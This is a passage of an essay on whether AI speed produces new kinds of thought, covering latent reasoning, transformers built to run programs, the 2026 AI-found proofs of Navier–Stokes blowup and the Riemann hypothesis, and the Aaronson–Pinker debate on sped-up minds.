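Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will capture kinds of thought that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. People have those abilities too, so this would at most bring machines closer to human thought. The theory also gives little reason to expect latent reasoning to go beyond what written reasoning can do. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes enough steps can solve every problem in P. Saunshi and colleagues prove that looping can substitute for writing, since a looped model can reproduce T steps of written reasoning in T loops.

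There is better evidence that latent reasoning takes less computation. On arithmetic, Coconut produced about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. It was less accurate, but when Hao and colleagues trained other models to leave out written steps without replacing them, accuracy fell much faster. Many written tokens only make a sentence grammatical, so a model that skips them avoids forward passes that contribute little to the answer.

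A large enough saving could still make an impractically slow task practical. For a graph of 100,000 nodes, the best known written method might take around 10 billion tokens, or about three years at 100 tokens a second. If no two connected nodes were more than 20 arrows apart, a model with long enough vectors would need about 20 continuous thoughts, or a fifth of a second at the same rate. But if the graph had a million arrows, an ordinary search program, which keeps a list of the nodes it has reached and follows each arrow once, could find the path in about a second.

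## Running a program inside a language model

A language model can find a path through a million arrows by writing an ordinary search program, having a processor run it, and reading the output. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) gives a much smaller example. The model writes a line of Python that prints 3 + 5. Outside software detects the code, pauses the model, runs the line, and inserts "8" into the text, and then the model continues. This joins a pattern matcher to a fast serial processor, as Bostrom proposed, but the two exchange only short pieces of text.

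Even this loose connection makes exact calculation much more accurate. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) tested small language models on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications of numbers with up to six digits. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B got 15.7% right on its own and 100% when outside software passed each calculation to Python. The model contributed little to the perfect score, because the outside software recognised the calculations itself. A person with paper could also do any of them in a few minutes, so the processor corrected a weakness of the model but didn't add an ability that people lack.

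### A computer made of attention

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced in its *Field Notes* a transformer that can itself execute C programs "for millions of steps". Christos Tzamos and colleagues had set the network's parameters so that its layers act as an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. The instructions are in WebAssembly, a simple machine language into which a compiler can translate C.

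A processor overwrites its memory as it works, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its text. Percepta's model therefore keeps a record that it never erases. Each instruction adds at most five tokens to the record, and the model reads a memory cell by finding the latest entry for that cell.

To add 3 and 5, the model uses a stack, a pile of numbers on which it can reach the top ones.

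| Instruction | Number written | Change in the stack's height |
|---|---|---|
| Put 3 on the stack | 3 | +1 |
| Put 5 on the stack | 5 | +1 |
| Replace the top two numbers with their sum | 8 | −1 |

For the third instruction, the model looks up the latest number at height 2, which is 5, and the latest at height 1, which is 3. It then writes 8 at height 1.

The model also uses attention to track the height. If attention weights all the earlier entries equally, it returns the average of their values. Here the average change is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or one third, and multiplying by the number of entries gives a height of 1.

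### Finding one memory cell in a million

In attention, each earlier token has a key vector and a value vector, and the current token has a query vector. To score each earlier token, the model multiplies each number in its key by the matching number in the query and adds up the products. Normally the model then mixes all the values, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Percepta's version returns only the value with the highest score, so the keys must give the highest score to the cell the model needs to read.

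Two numbers per key are enough. The key for cell j is (2j, −j²), and the query for cell i is (i, 1). Their score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The subtracted part is zero when j equals i and at least 1 for any other cell. If the record contains cells 3, 5 and 8 and the model is looking up cell 5, the scores are 21, 25 and 16.

If the program writes to a cell twice, the cell has two identical keys, which tie. At height 1 in the example, the record holds both 3 and 8, and averaging them would give 5.5. One remedy is to add a tiny bonus to the second number of each key, slightly larger for each new entry, so that the latest entry scores highest.

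Ordinary attention computes a score for every earlier token, so each new token takes longer than the last. With two-dimensional keys, the model can avoid most of this work. The keys for cells 1, 2, 3 and so on lie along a curve, and the scores along it rise to a single peak and then fall. A search can therefore start by comparing two neighbouring keys in the middle. If the one on the right has the higher score, the peak can't be to the left of that pair, so the search discards that half and repeats the comparison in the middle of what remains. It finds the correct cell among a million after about 20 comparisons, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

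The search saves more computation as the record gets longer. By the time a model has written a million tokens, ordinary attention has computed about 500 billion scores in each attention head (a unit that does lookups), while the search needs about 20 million comparisons.

The search reduces total work but not serial depth. A machine with a million processors could score all the keys at once and find the highest score by comparing them in pairs, which also takes about 20 rounds. The search lets a single processor core do the lookup in a similar number of steps.

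The shortcut doesn't extend well to the keys in language models, which usually contain dozens of numbers each. Points around the edge of a flat shape have a natural order, which can be used to choose the direction of a search. Tzamos says a similar method works in three dimensions but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, notes that nobody knows a comparably fast exact method for keys of arbitrary length.

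### A small network and a hard Sudoku

Percepta's transformer uses vectors of 36 numbers, divided among 18 attention heads. Its seven layers have about 64,000 parameters in total, less than a hundredth as many as the Tiny Recursive Model. It generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor.

Percepta tested it with a Sudoku solver compiled into WebAssembly. The transformer solved every puzzle in the test sets, and took less than three minutes on a famously hard one by Arto Inkala. At 30,000 tokens a second, it can write 5.4 million tokens in three minutes. If it made an average of one random error per million tokens, it would have less than a 1% chance of writing five million without a mistake. Because the program supplies the method for solving Sudoku, the puzzles test the transformer's accuracy over a very long serial chain rather than its knowledge of the game.

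Percepta's article included the code for the network's layout but not the parameters that make it work as a computer. Others soon reproduced the main idea. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes how a software architect with no background in machine-learning research had an AI system rebuild the design in a day and a half. The rebuilt version had 12 instructions and 964 parameters. On every test program, including one for the Fibonacci sequence, it produced exactly the same tokens as an ordinary interpreter. With 50,000 entries in memory, the fast lookup was 35 times as fast as checking every entry. The project's code page, *llm as computer*, now lists 55 instructions.

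*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes another project, Qwenputer, in which the programmer Divyansh Agrawal added layers that act as a 32-bit processor to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. The model can also hold a conversation.

### A computer with one instruction

The idea of programming a transformer by choosing its parameters is older. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer designed to carry out a single kind of instruction, SUBLEQ. SUBLEQ subtracts the number in cell A from the number in cell B and stores the result in B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction.

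This is enough to write any program. To add 3 and 5, for example, a program can subtract 3 from a spare cell that contains 0, which leaves −3, and then subtract −3 from 5 to get 8.

Giannou and colleagues' network has at most 13 layers, however long the program is, and each pass through them executes one instruction. The output then becomes the next input, so the network can overwrite its memory. Each address is a row of 1s and −1s, and two addresses get the highest matching score only when every digit matches. An address among 1,024 cells needs ten digits, while Percepta's method uses two numbers. The network compares each address with every position in its input, which makes large memories slow.

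Proofs that transformers can run any program often use a Turing machine, which moves along its memory one cell at a time and may need a million steps to reach a distant one. Later designs simulate a computer that can access any memory address directly. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) does this with a separate group of attention heads for each line of the program. All the groups look up their data at once, so a longer program makes the network wider but no deeper. Moritz Brösamle uses binary attention keys and accepts only exact matches, so software can store the entries in a dictionary and find any of them without a search. The time per token therefore doesn't depend on the length of the text.

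### Compiled or learned

One objection to Percepta's demonstration is that the transformer didn't learn to compute. People used a compiler to work out its parameters, much as they would design a circuit, so it is hardly surprising that it can run programs.

The rebuilders on austegard.com also tried to teach a network the same thing through ordinary training, which proved difficult. Their network completed 39 of 50 test programs without an error. It could fetch both numbers for an addition but could not learn to add them reliably while also learning to handle the other instructions.

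Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters on random programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed. Every step in MicroPy either looks something up or replaces one expression with a simpler one. The language has no built-in addition, so programs add binary numbers digit by digit, and the network never has to do a whole sum in one step. That may be why it avoided the difficulty that the other trained network couldn't overcome.

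Xu and colleagues then tested the network on programs that people had written, including binary multiplication and a solver for small logic problems. It predicted every token correctly. Its longest run had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the maximum for its training programs. Outside software deleted each piece of intermediate work once the network had its result, so the network never had to handle more than 4,096 tokens at once.

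This shows that training can produce a reliable interpreter, at least for a language designed to make each step easy. The interpreter is very slow, since it took thousands of lines to multiply numbers up to 1,023.

Bostrom's claim may not depend on whether a machine learned its serial processor or engineers built it in. He expected programmers to develop algorithms for digital hardware, and people don't learn most of the machinery behind their own eyesight either. A machine's ability to learn matters more for algorithms that nobody has thought of, because engineers can't compile those.

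### Slower than the processor underneath

A second objection is that the demonstration makes a fast serial processor slow. At five tokens per instruction, 30,000 tokens a second is 6,000 instructions a second. A 2-gigahertz processor that completes one instruction per cycle is about 330,000 times as fast. Percepta's transformer runs on such a processor, which could have run the C program directly. The fastest version in *llm as computer* reaches 126 million steps a second, which is still only a sixteenth of that processor's speed.

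Running a program inside a full language model takes even more computation. Chawla and Dhiman describe an extension of Qwenputer that can run a tiny story-writing model as a program, but each character of the story takes about 25,000 passes through the added layers. They also designed a different story-writing model whose calculations fit directly into a language model's layers, so it produces one character per pass. This model predicts text less well than the tiny one, and they do not claim that building it in is faster or takes less computation than running a small model separately on the same computer.

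A person with a laptop can run the same programs as a language model with a code tool, so the model has no new ability on problems that depend on one long calculation, whether it takes a thousand steps or a trillion.

The difference is that a machine could use a processor far more often than a person can. If a person takes 20 seconds to type a request and read the answer, they could make 75 million requests in a waking lifetime of 1.5 billion seconds. A machine that could consult a processor several thousand times a second would need only a few hours to make that many.

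### Thousands of requests in one train of thought

Tzamos argues that a model with a built-in processor never has to stop and wait for an answer. Suppose a request to an outside processor takes 0.4 seconds, most of it spent writing the code and passing the result back. Percepta's transformer can carry out 2,400 instructions in that time. If the program is already in its text, it would be quicker than the outside processor at short calculations but slower at long ones. A thousand calculations of 100 instructions each would take 17 seconds inside the model and almost seven minutes outside it.

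But a model can often replace a thousand separate requests with one program. To test a million numbers for some property, for example, it can write a loop. Frequent exchanges help only if, between calculations, the model must make a judgement it can't easily write as code, such as whether a game position looks promising.

Chess programs provide the best evidence that such exchanges can help. AlphaZero's search program and its neural network exchange results tens of thousands of times a second. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela with 400 rounds of this kind of search scored about 93% against the version that looked only one move ahead. The search program and the network were separate pieces of software, which suggests that frequent exchanges matter more than whether the program is stored in the network's parameters. However, chess has exact rules, unlike most subjects of thought.

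The closest test for language comes from Tanmay Sah, who built arithmetic circuits into two language models without any training. The models could then calculate in the middle of a sentence. In 50 tests of this, Granite, one of the two models, gave the right answer and carried on writing 98% of the time, up from 26% without the circuit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the same arithmetic test as before and on 1,319 school word problems.

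| Model | Arithmetic, original | Arithmetic, with circuit | Word problems, original | Word problems, with circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 15.7 | 97.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 47.3 | 99.5 | 75.6 | 76.4 |

Near-perfect arithmetic raised scores on the word problems by less than one point. These problems mostly involve small numbers that the models could already handle, and the models' remaining mistakes probably come from choosing the wrong calculation. A test with harder arithmetic might show a larger benefit.

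The circuit also gives only limited support to the claim about serial speed, because it adds exact calculation in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, without a long chain of serial steps. It responds only when the text contains a sum in the right form, whereas the kind of mind Bostrom describes would decide when exact steps were worth taking.

Unlike arithmetic circuits, a built-in interpreter writes down every intermediate state of a program, so the rest of the model could attend to those states while analysing the code. It might detect that a running total had turned negative long before the program gave a wrong answer. This would be a step towards Sotala's codic cortex, although recognising at a glance that two different-looking programs do the same thing would require more than running them. A model with outside tools can also get a list of intermediate states, so the built-in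 version would again mainly save time.

Tzamos's transformer is far too small to hold a conversation, and he suggests pairing it with a slower, more general model. If both were parts of one network, training might teach them to work together. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change to it would affect the answer. Training can't trace that effect through an outside program, but in principle it could do so through calculations done by the network's own layers.

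However, the rule that makes Percepta's lookup fast also hinders training. The lookup returns only the highest-scoring value, so a slight change to the query usually selects the same cell and gives no information about which way to adjust. Brösamle's exact matches have the same problem. He solves it by training with a softer version that mixes several values, then gradually sharpening it until only one remains. He trained language models with up to 834 million parameters this way. The larger ones predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers roughly half their size.

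## The mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

A processor built into a language model can follow instructions for millions of steps, but someone has to supply them, whereas research mathematicians have to find an argument when nobody knows the steps. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people improved substantially on its result within weeks.

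Much larger results followed between September and November. If machines think in ways that people don't, these proofs are a good place to look for evidence of it.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance instead of as separate molecules. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether this description could fail through a "blowup", in which a smooth flow somewhere reaches infinite speed within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

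OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, and its speed grows without limit although the total energy stays finite.

The force may sound like cheating, because one can choose any flow and then work out the force that would produce it. But if the flow reaches infinite speed, the force usually becomes infinite too, and the problem doesn't allow that. A much simpler equation shows how a speed can become infinite without an infinite force. Suppose a speed v obeys

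rate of change of v = v² + force

and that v = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time. The speed is 1 at the start, 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and infinite at t = 1. Its rate of change is 1/(1 − t)², which equals v², so the force is zero throughout. In OpenAI's vortex, the terms for acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the transfer of momentum all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

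People had already done much of the work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI relied heavily on a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed since Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation. They build a flow from an infinite series of layers. Tao (2026) explains that each layer is a small, rapidly varying disturbance, and that the slower motion already present amplifies this disturbance until it dominates and the next layer can begin. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the force they applied to the fluid was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

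OpenAI's construction has other human precedents. For example, Daneri and Székelyhidi had already used oscillations to produce a chosen stress in a fluid. The agents' main contribution was to make the force smooth.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others that they can blow up. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents proved blowup for the Euler equations with no external force.

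After that, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. (Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the same problem, has suggested that OpenAI's system benefited from his use of the company's models, while OpenAI denies seeing his work.)

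If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole period, the total would be

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running

The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI committed most of its agents only after the Euler result. If the Euler agents started at the beginning and took 50 hours, the full group had about 38 hours left, which gives 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years. The token count gives a similar estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would take a single model 41 years at 100 tokens a second.

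No line of thought could last longer than 88 hours, even if the agents passed it from one to another. At 100 tokens a second, the longest possible line of thought would contain 32 million tokens. The agents wrote at least 4,000 times that many in total.

A person could think through a chain of about that length. OpenAI has not published the model's design, but DeepSeek-V3, which passes through 6,100 layers a second, would pass through 1.9 billion in 88 hours. Neurons that fire one after another every 5 milliseconds would take about five and a half months of 16-hour days to complete as many steps. If each layer counts as six steps, they would take a little under three years, which is less than the seven years Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem.

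If the same agents had run at one-fiftieth of the serial speed, they would have found the same proof, but it would have taken them six months instead of less than four days.

The agents also seem to have worked mostly independently of each other. They sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, and wrote an average of 48,000 tokens for each message they sent. They were more like many mathematicians who occasionally write to each other than like one mind thinking extremely fast.

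OpenAI may not have needed so many agents. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a fiftieth of the lower estimate for Navier–Stokes. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results that together took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at several million dollars. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through that proof, so the outcome depended on training as well as on the number of agents.

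### A new code for unique games

Suppose you can set a roomful of clocks however you like, and you have a list of demands such as "clock B must be three hours ahead of clock A". If every demand can be met, the task is easy, because once you set one clock, the demands determine every clock connected to it. But if the best possible setting meets only 99% of the demands, following them from clock to clock soon leads to a contradiction, and you can't tell which demand to ignore.

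The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is that if the dial has enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list for which some setting meets 99% from a list for which no setting meets more than 1%. The conjecture also covers any other percentages close to 100 and 0. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

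On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving for years, along with more than 370 other results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean version, but that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

Her main comment was about the code in the proof. Arguments in this field often replace each value, such as the time on a clock, with a long string of bits, which a tester can check by reading only a few bits. The standard "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. A dial with 12 hours has 2¹², or 4,096, such questions, because each question corresponds to a different set of hours for which the answer is yes. A noise test picks two questions whose correct answers differ for only a few hours on the dial, and checks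 that the string records the same answer to both. A correct encoding usually passes, while a string that blends many different times fails more often.

Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" instead of using the long code or a later "short code". She called the recursive construction of the new code "some alien craziness". This proof is the best evidence among the 2026 proofs for thinking that differs from people's, because an expert who had spent years on the problem didn't recognise its central idea.

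But she sent these text messages on the night of the release, about a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask Astra for some basic properties of the construction, which it pieced together from claims all over the paper, so some of the strangeness may come from how the paper is written. She also still thinks a proof may exist that uses a more natural code, based on half-spaces.

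Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own before the proof appeared.

Other results in the release suggest different reasons why people had failed. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's system proved that it can, the opposite of what most researchers expected. People who expect a statement to be false have less reason to look for a proof, however quickly they think. The system also found a faster method for multiplying large grids of numbers, using a completely different approach from the one researchers had been refining.

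*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes that most of the October results came from a single prompt. This means people gave little guidance, but it doesn't show how the computation was organised, since one prompt can start one long chain of reasoning or thousands of short ones.

### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

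Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. As a rule of thumb, a number x has a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, so the rule is off by about 130. Up to a trillion, it is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion primes.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 for a million and a million for a trillion. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a particular line. The generalised hypothesis extends this claim to related functions, which describe how the primes divide among groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

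In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of nontrivial zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, an AI proof had established that no nontrivial zero lies more than 3/8 from that line.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several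 independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

A written version of the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. He first said it would fill more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke.

Reading 16 hours a day, a person could get through all of the proof's Lean code in a little over eight years at ten seconds a line, or about 50 years at a minute a line. The solver's proof of Schur number five has 11 trillion clauses, too many for one person to read.

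According to Kakaes, Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

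If so, the proof depends heavily on earlier human work, and on more of it than any one person is likely to know well. A language model learns from papers in every branch of number theory, so its breadth of knowledge is a more obvious advantage here than its speed. The proof may also contain new ideas, but in November it was too early to tell, because there was so much code and no explanation.

### When people work closely with the models

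On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that both proofs involved heavy use of AI and that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the paths experts expected to work.

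That path starts from a flow that keeps repeating itself at a smaller scale. Suppose each repetition is half the size of the last. In the Navier–Stokes equations, it then moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, all the repetitions together take

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

The speed doubles infinitely many times before then, so it becomes infinite.

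A computer can find such a flow only approximately, so the mathematicians have to prove that an exact one lies nearby. In a simple example of such a proof, 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, so the exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, although nobody has written out all its digits.

Fast calculation helps to find the approximate flow, which takes more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand, but mathematicians already used computers for this. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a likely blowup in the Euler equations, and similar methods then came to dominate the field.

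The collaboration also shows that people can make an AI-written proof much more readable. In August, while Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on the forced Euler equations, Alpöge sent Buckmaster an AI-written proof that Buckmaster called "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two then spent weeks rewriting the arguments, and Buckmaster was able to explain some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. Tao considers the later proof for the unforced Euler equations readable. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up.

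### How quickly mathematicians caught up

Experts have understood some AI proofs within weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they understood the proof about zeros and the 3/8 limit by 19 October. That day, Tao posted a sketch of a proof that rules out Siegel zeros, which would be severe violations of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The next day, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invited people to explore the argument by using AI tools to apply it to an older problem.

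OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may take longer. The company told Buckmaster that the proof was about 100 pages long, which is not unusual for a major result. But Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the written argument may be learning a different proof from the one the computer checked.

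People have hardly begun to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that nobody can reasonably claim to understand it. Kevin Buzzard, a leading Lean user, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede's IAI TV essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argues that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not. All three responded within days or weeks, so these are early verdicts.

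Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that distilling the ideas will take years, because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". By then, AI systems may have proved many more theorems. If each builds on the last, people could fall further and further behind. The machines' speed would then matter a great deal, even though people could understand any one of the proofs with enough time.

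Mathematicians may also learn less if AI gives them a finished answer. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so mathematicians care about the problem largely for the methods they develop while working on it.

### More workers, or different ideas?

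*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's description of the September result as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Like Deep Blue, the Navier–Stokes run got much of its speed from working in parallel, and it depended far more on the number of agents than on the length of any chain of reasoning.

The 2026 proofs can be read as human-style mathematics done by machines, with more workers and less waiting. The forced Navier–Stokes proof builds on a strategy that two people invented, the unforced one follows an expected path, and the Riemann proof draws on decades of number theory. Even Moshkovitz's judgement on unique games leaves room for a more natural proof. After OpenAI's announcement, Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to do it themselves, which suggests he thought he and Córdoba might have succeeded.

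The main difficulty with this reading is that people had already spent so much time on these problems. If just five mathematicians at a time had worked full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, they would have put in 835 years of work. The Navier–Stokes agents put in at most 100 years, so the amount of thought can't fully explain such results.

But most of that human work came before the necessary tools existed. For forced blowup, the promising strategy was only a few years old, and Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba were unusual in pursuing it. Four people working on it full-time for five years would have put in 20 years of work, less than half the lower estimate for the agents. The number of workers could therefore explain the Navier–Stokes proof better than it explains a proof of a much older conjecture.

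The set of problems that AI systems have solved can also be misleading. In September, OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to this concern from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people could once ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that they had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

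A result from 23 November suggests that the ability is not limited to one system or one lucky idea. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s that two classes of algebraic problem differ. Aaronson notes that they prove different bounds. In Anthropic's proof, the number of steps needed for a certain calculation on an n-by-n grid of numbers grows at least like an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while in OpenAI's the power is 5/4. The proofs therefore probably differ in at least some steps.

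People may have missed these proofs because they specialise in narrow fields, follow the approaches that colleagues use, guess wrongly which statements are true, or are unwilling to spend years on an ugly construction. A machine could avoid all of these problems without being fast. If the new code in the unique games proof came from a kind of thinking that people lack, serial speed is only one possible source of that thinking.

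### Evidence that could decide

The most direct test would divide the same total amount of computation among different numbers of agents. OpenAI's upper figure of 880,000 agent-hours could be

- a million agents for 53 minutes
- 10,000 agents for 88 hours
- 100 agents for about a year

If a million agents with less than an hour each could find the proof, long chains of reasoning would be unnecessary. If only the small group could find it, serial depth would matter much more than the September run suggests. The experiment would have to use an open problem or a model that has never seen the solution.

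With less effort, OpenAI could trace the finished proof back through its records of the 2.7 million messages. This would show which discoveries depended on earlier ones and how long the longest chain of useful steps took, which might be far less than 88 hours.

Researchers could test whether AI systems produce new ideas by training a model only on mathematics from before 2021 and seeing whether it invents something like Martínez-Zoroa's cascade. If it could not, but could complete the proof once it was given the cascade, that would support the view that these systems mainly extend human ideas.

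Complexity theorists can also study the new code from the unique games proof and try to use it on other problems without AI help. If they still can't do this after years of study, even with AI systems to explain the code, the case for a different kind of thought would be much stronger. They would still have to find out whether the idea needed a long chain of serial steps.

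## A human genius run a thousand times faster

Nobody yet knows how the AI systems of 2026 found their proofs, so it is hard to tell what their speed contributed. An older thought experiment avoids this difficulty by starting with a human mind and changing only its speed. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagines a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and a thousandth of 11 years is four days.) In a year, it would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson expects nearly everyone would call this machine superintelligent.

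### Pinker's objections

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at particular things, and that running them faster doesn't add missing ones. Einstein was much less impressive on quantum physics than on relativity, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could keep humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubts that giving such advice in seconds would make a machine superintelligent.

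He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly shorten the time needed to find the right one. A scientist has to look in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and finding that part depends on the quality of the scientist's thinking. Finally, science needs experiments, which faster thinking would not speed up.

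Aaronson thought the point about searching involved a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein would already be as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before being sped up. He had chosen Einstein, instead of a mind with even better shortcuts, because a better mind might turn out to be impossible. If thinking is a form of computation, a simulated Einstein is possible in principle, and so is a faster one. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might have achieved little more in a thousand years than in his lifetime, but considered that a radical view that needs an argument.

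This answers Pinker as far as blind search is concerned. It doesn't tell us how much more Einstein's particular shortcuts would have found.

A month later, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but which correspond to no real mechanism. Aaronson responded with a different example, a mind as far above the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as von Neumann was above an average person. He sees no reason to think human brains are near the physical limit, since the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size, and evolution never selected them for algebraic number theory. His argument that better minds are possible does not depend on their running faster than human ones.

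### What a constant speedup buys

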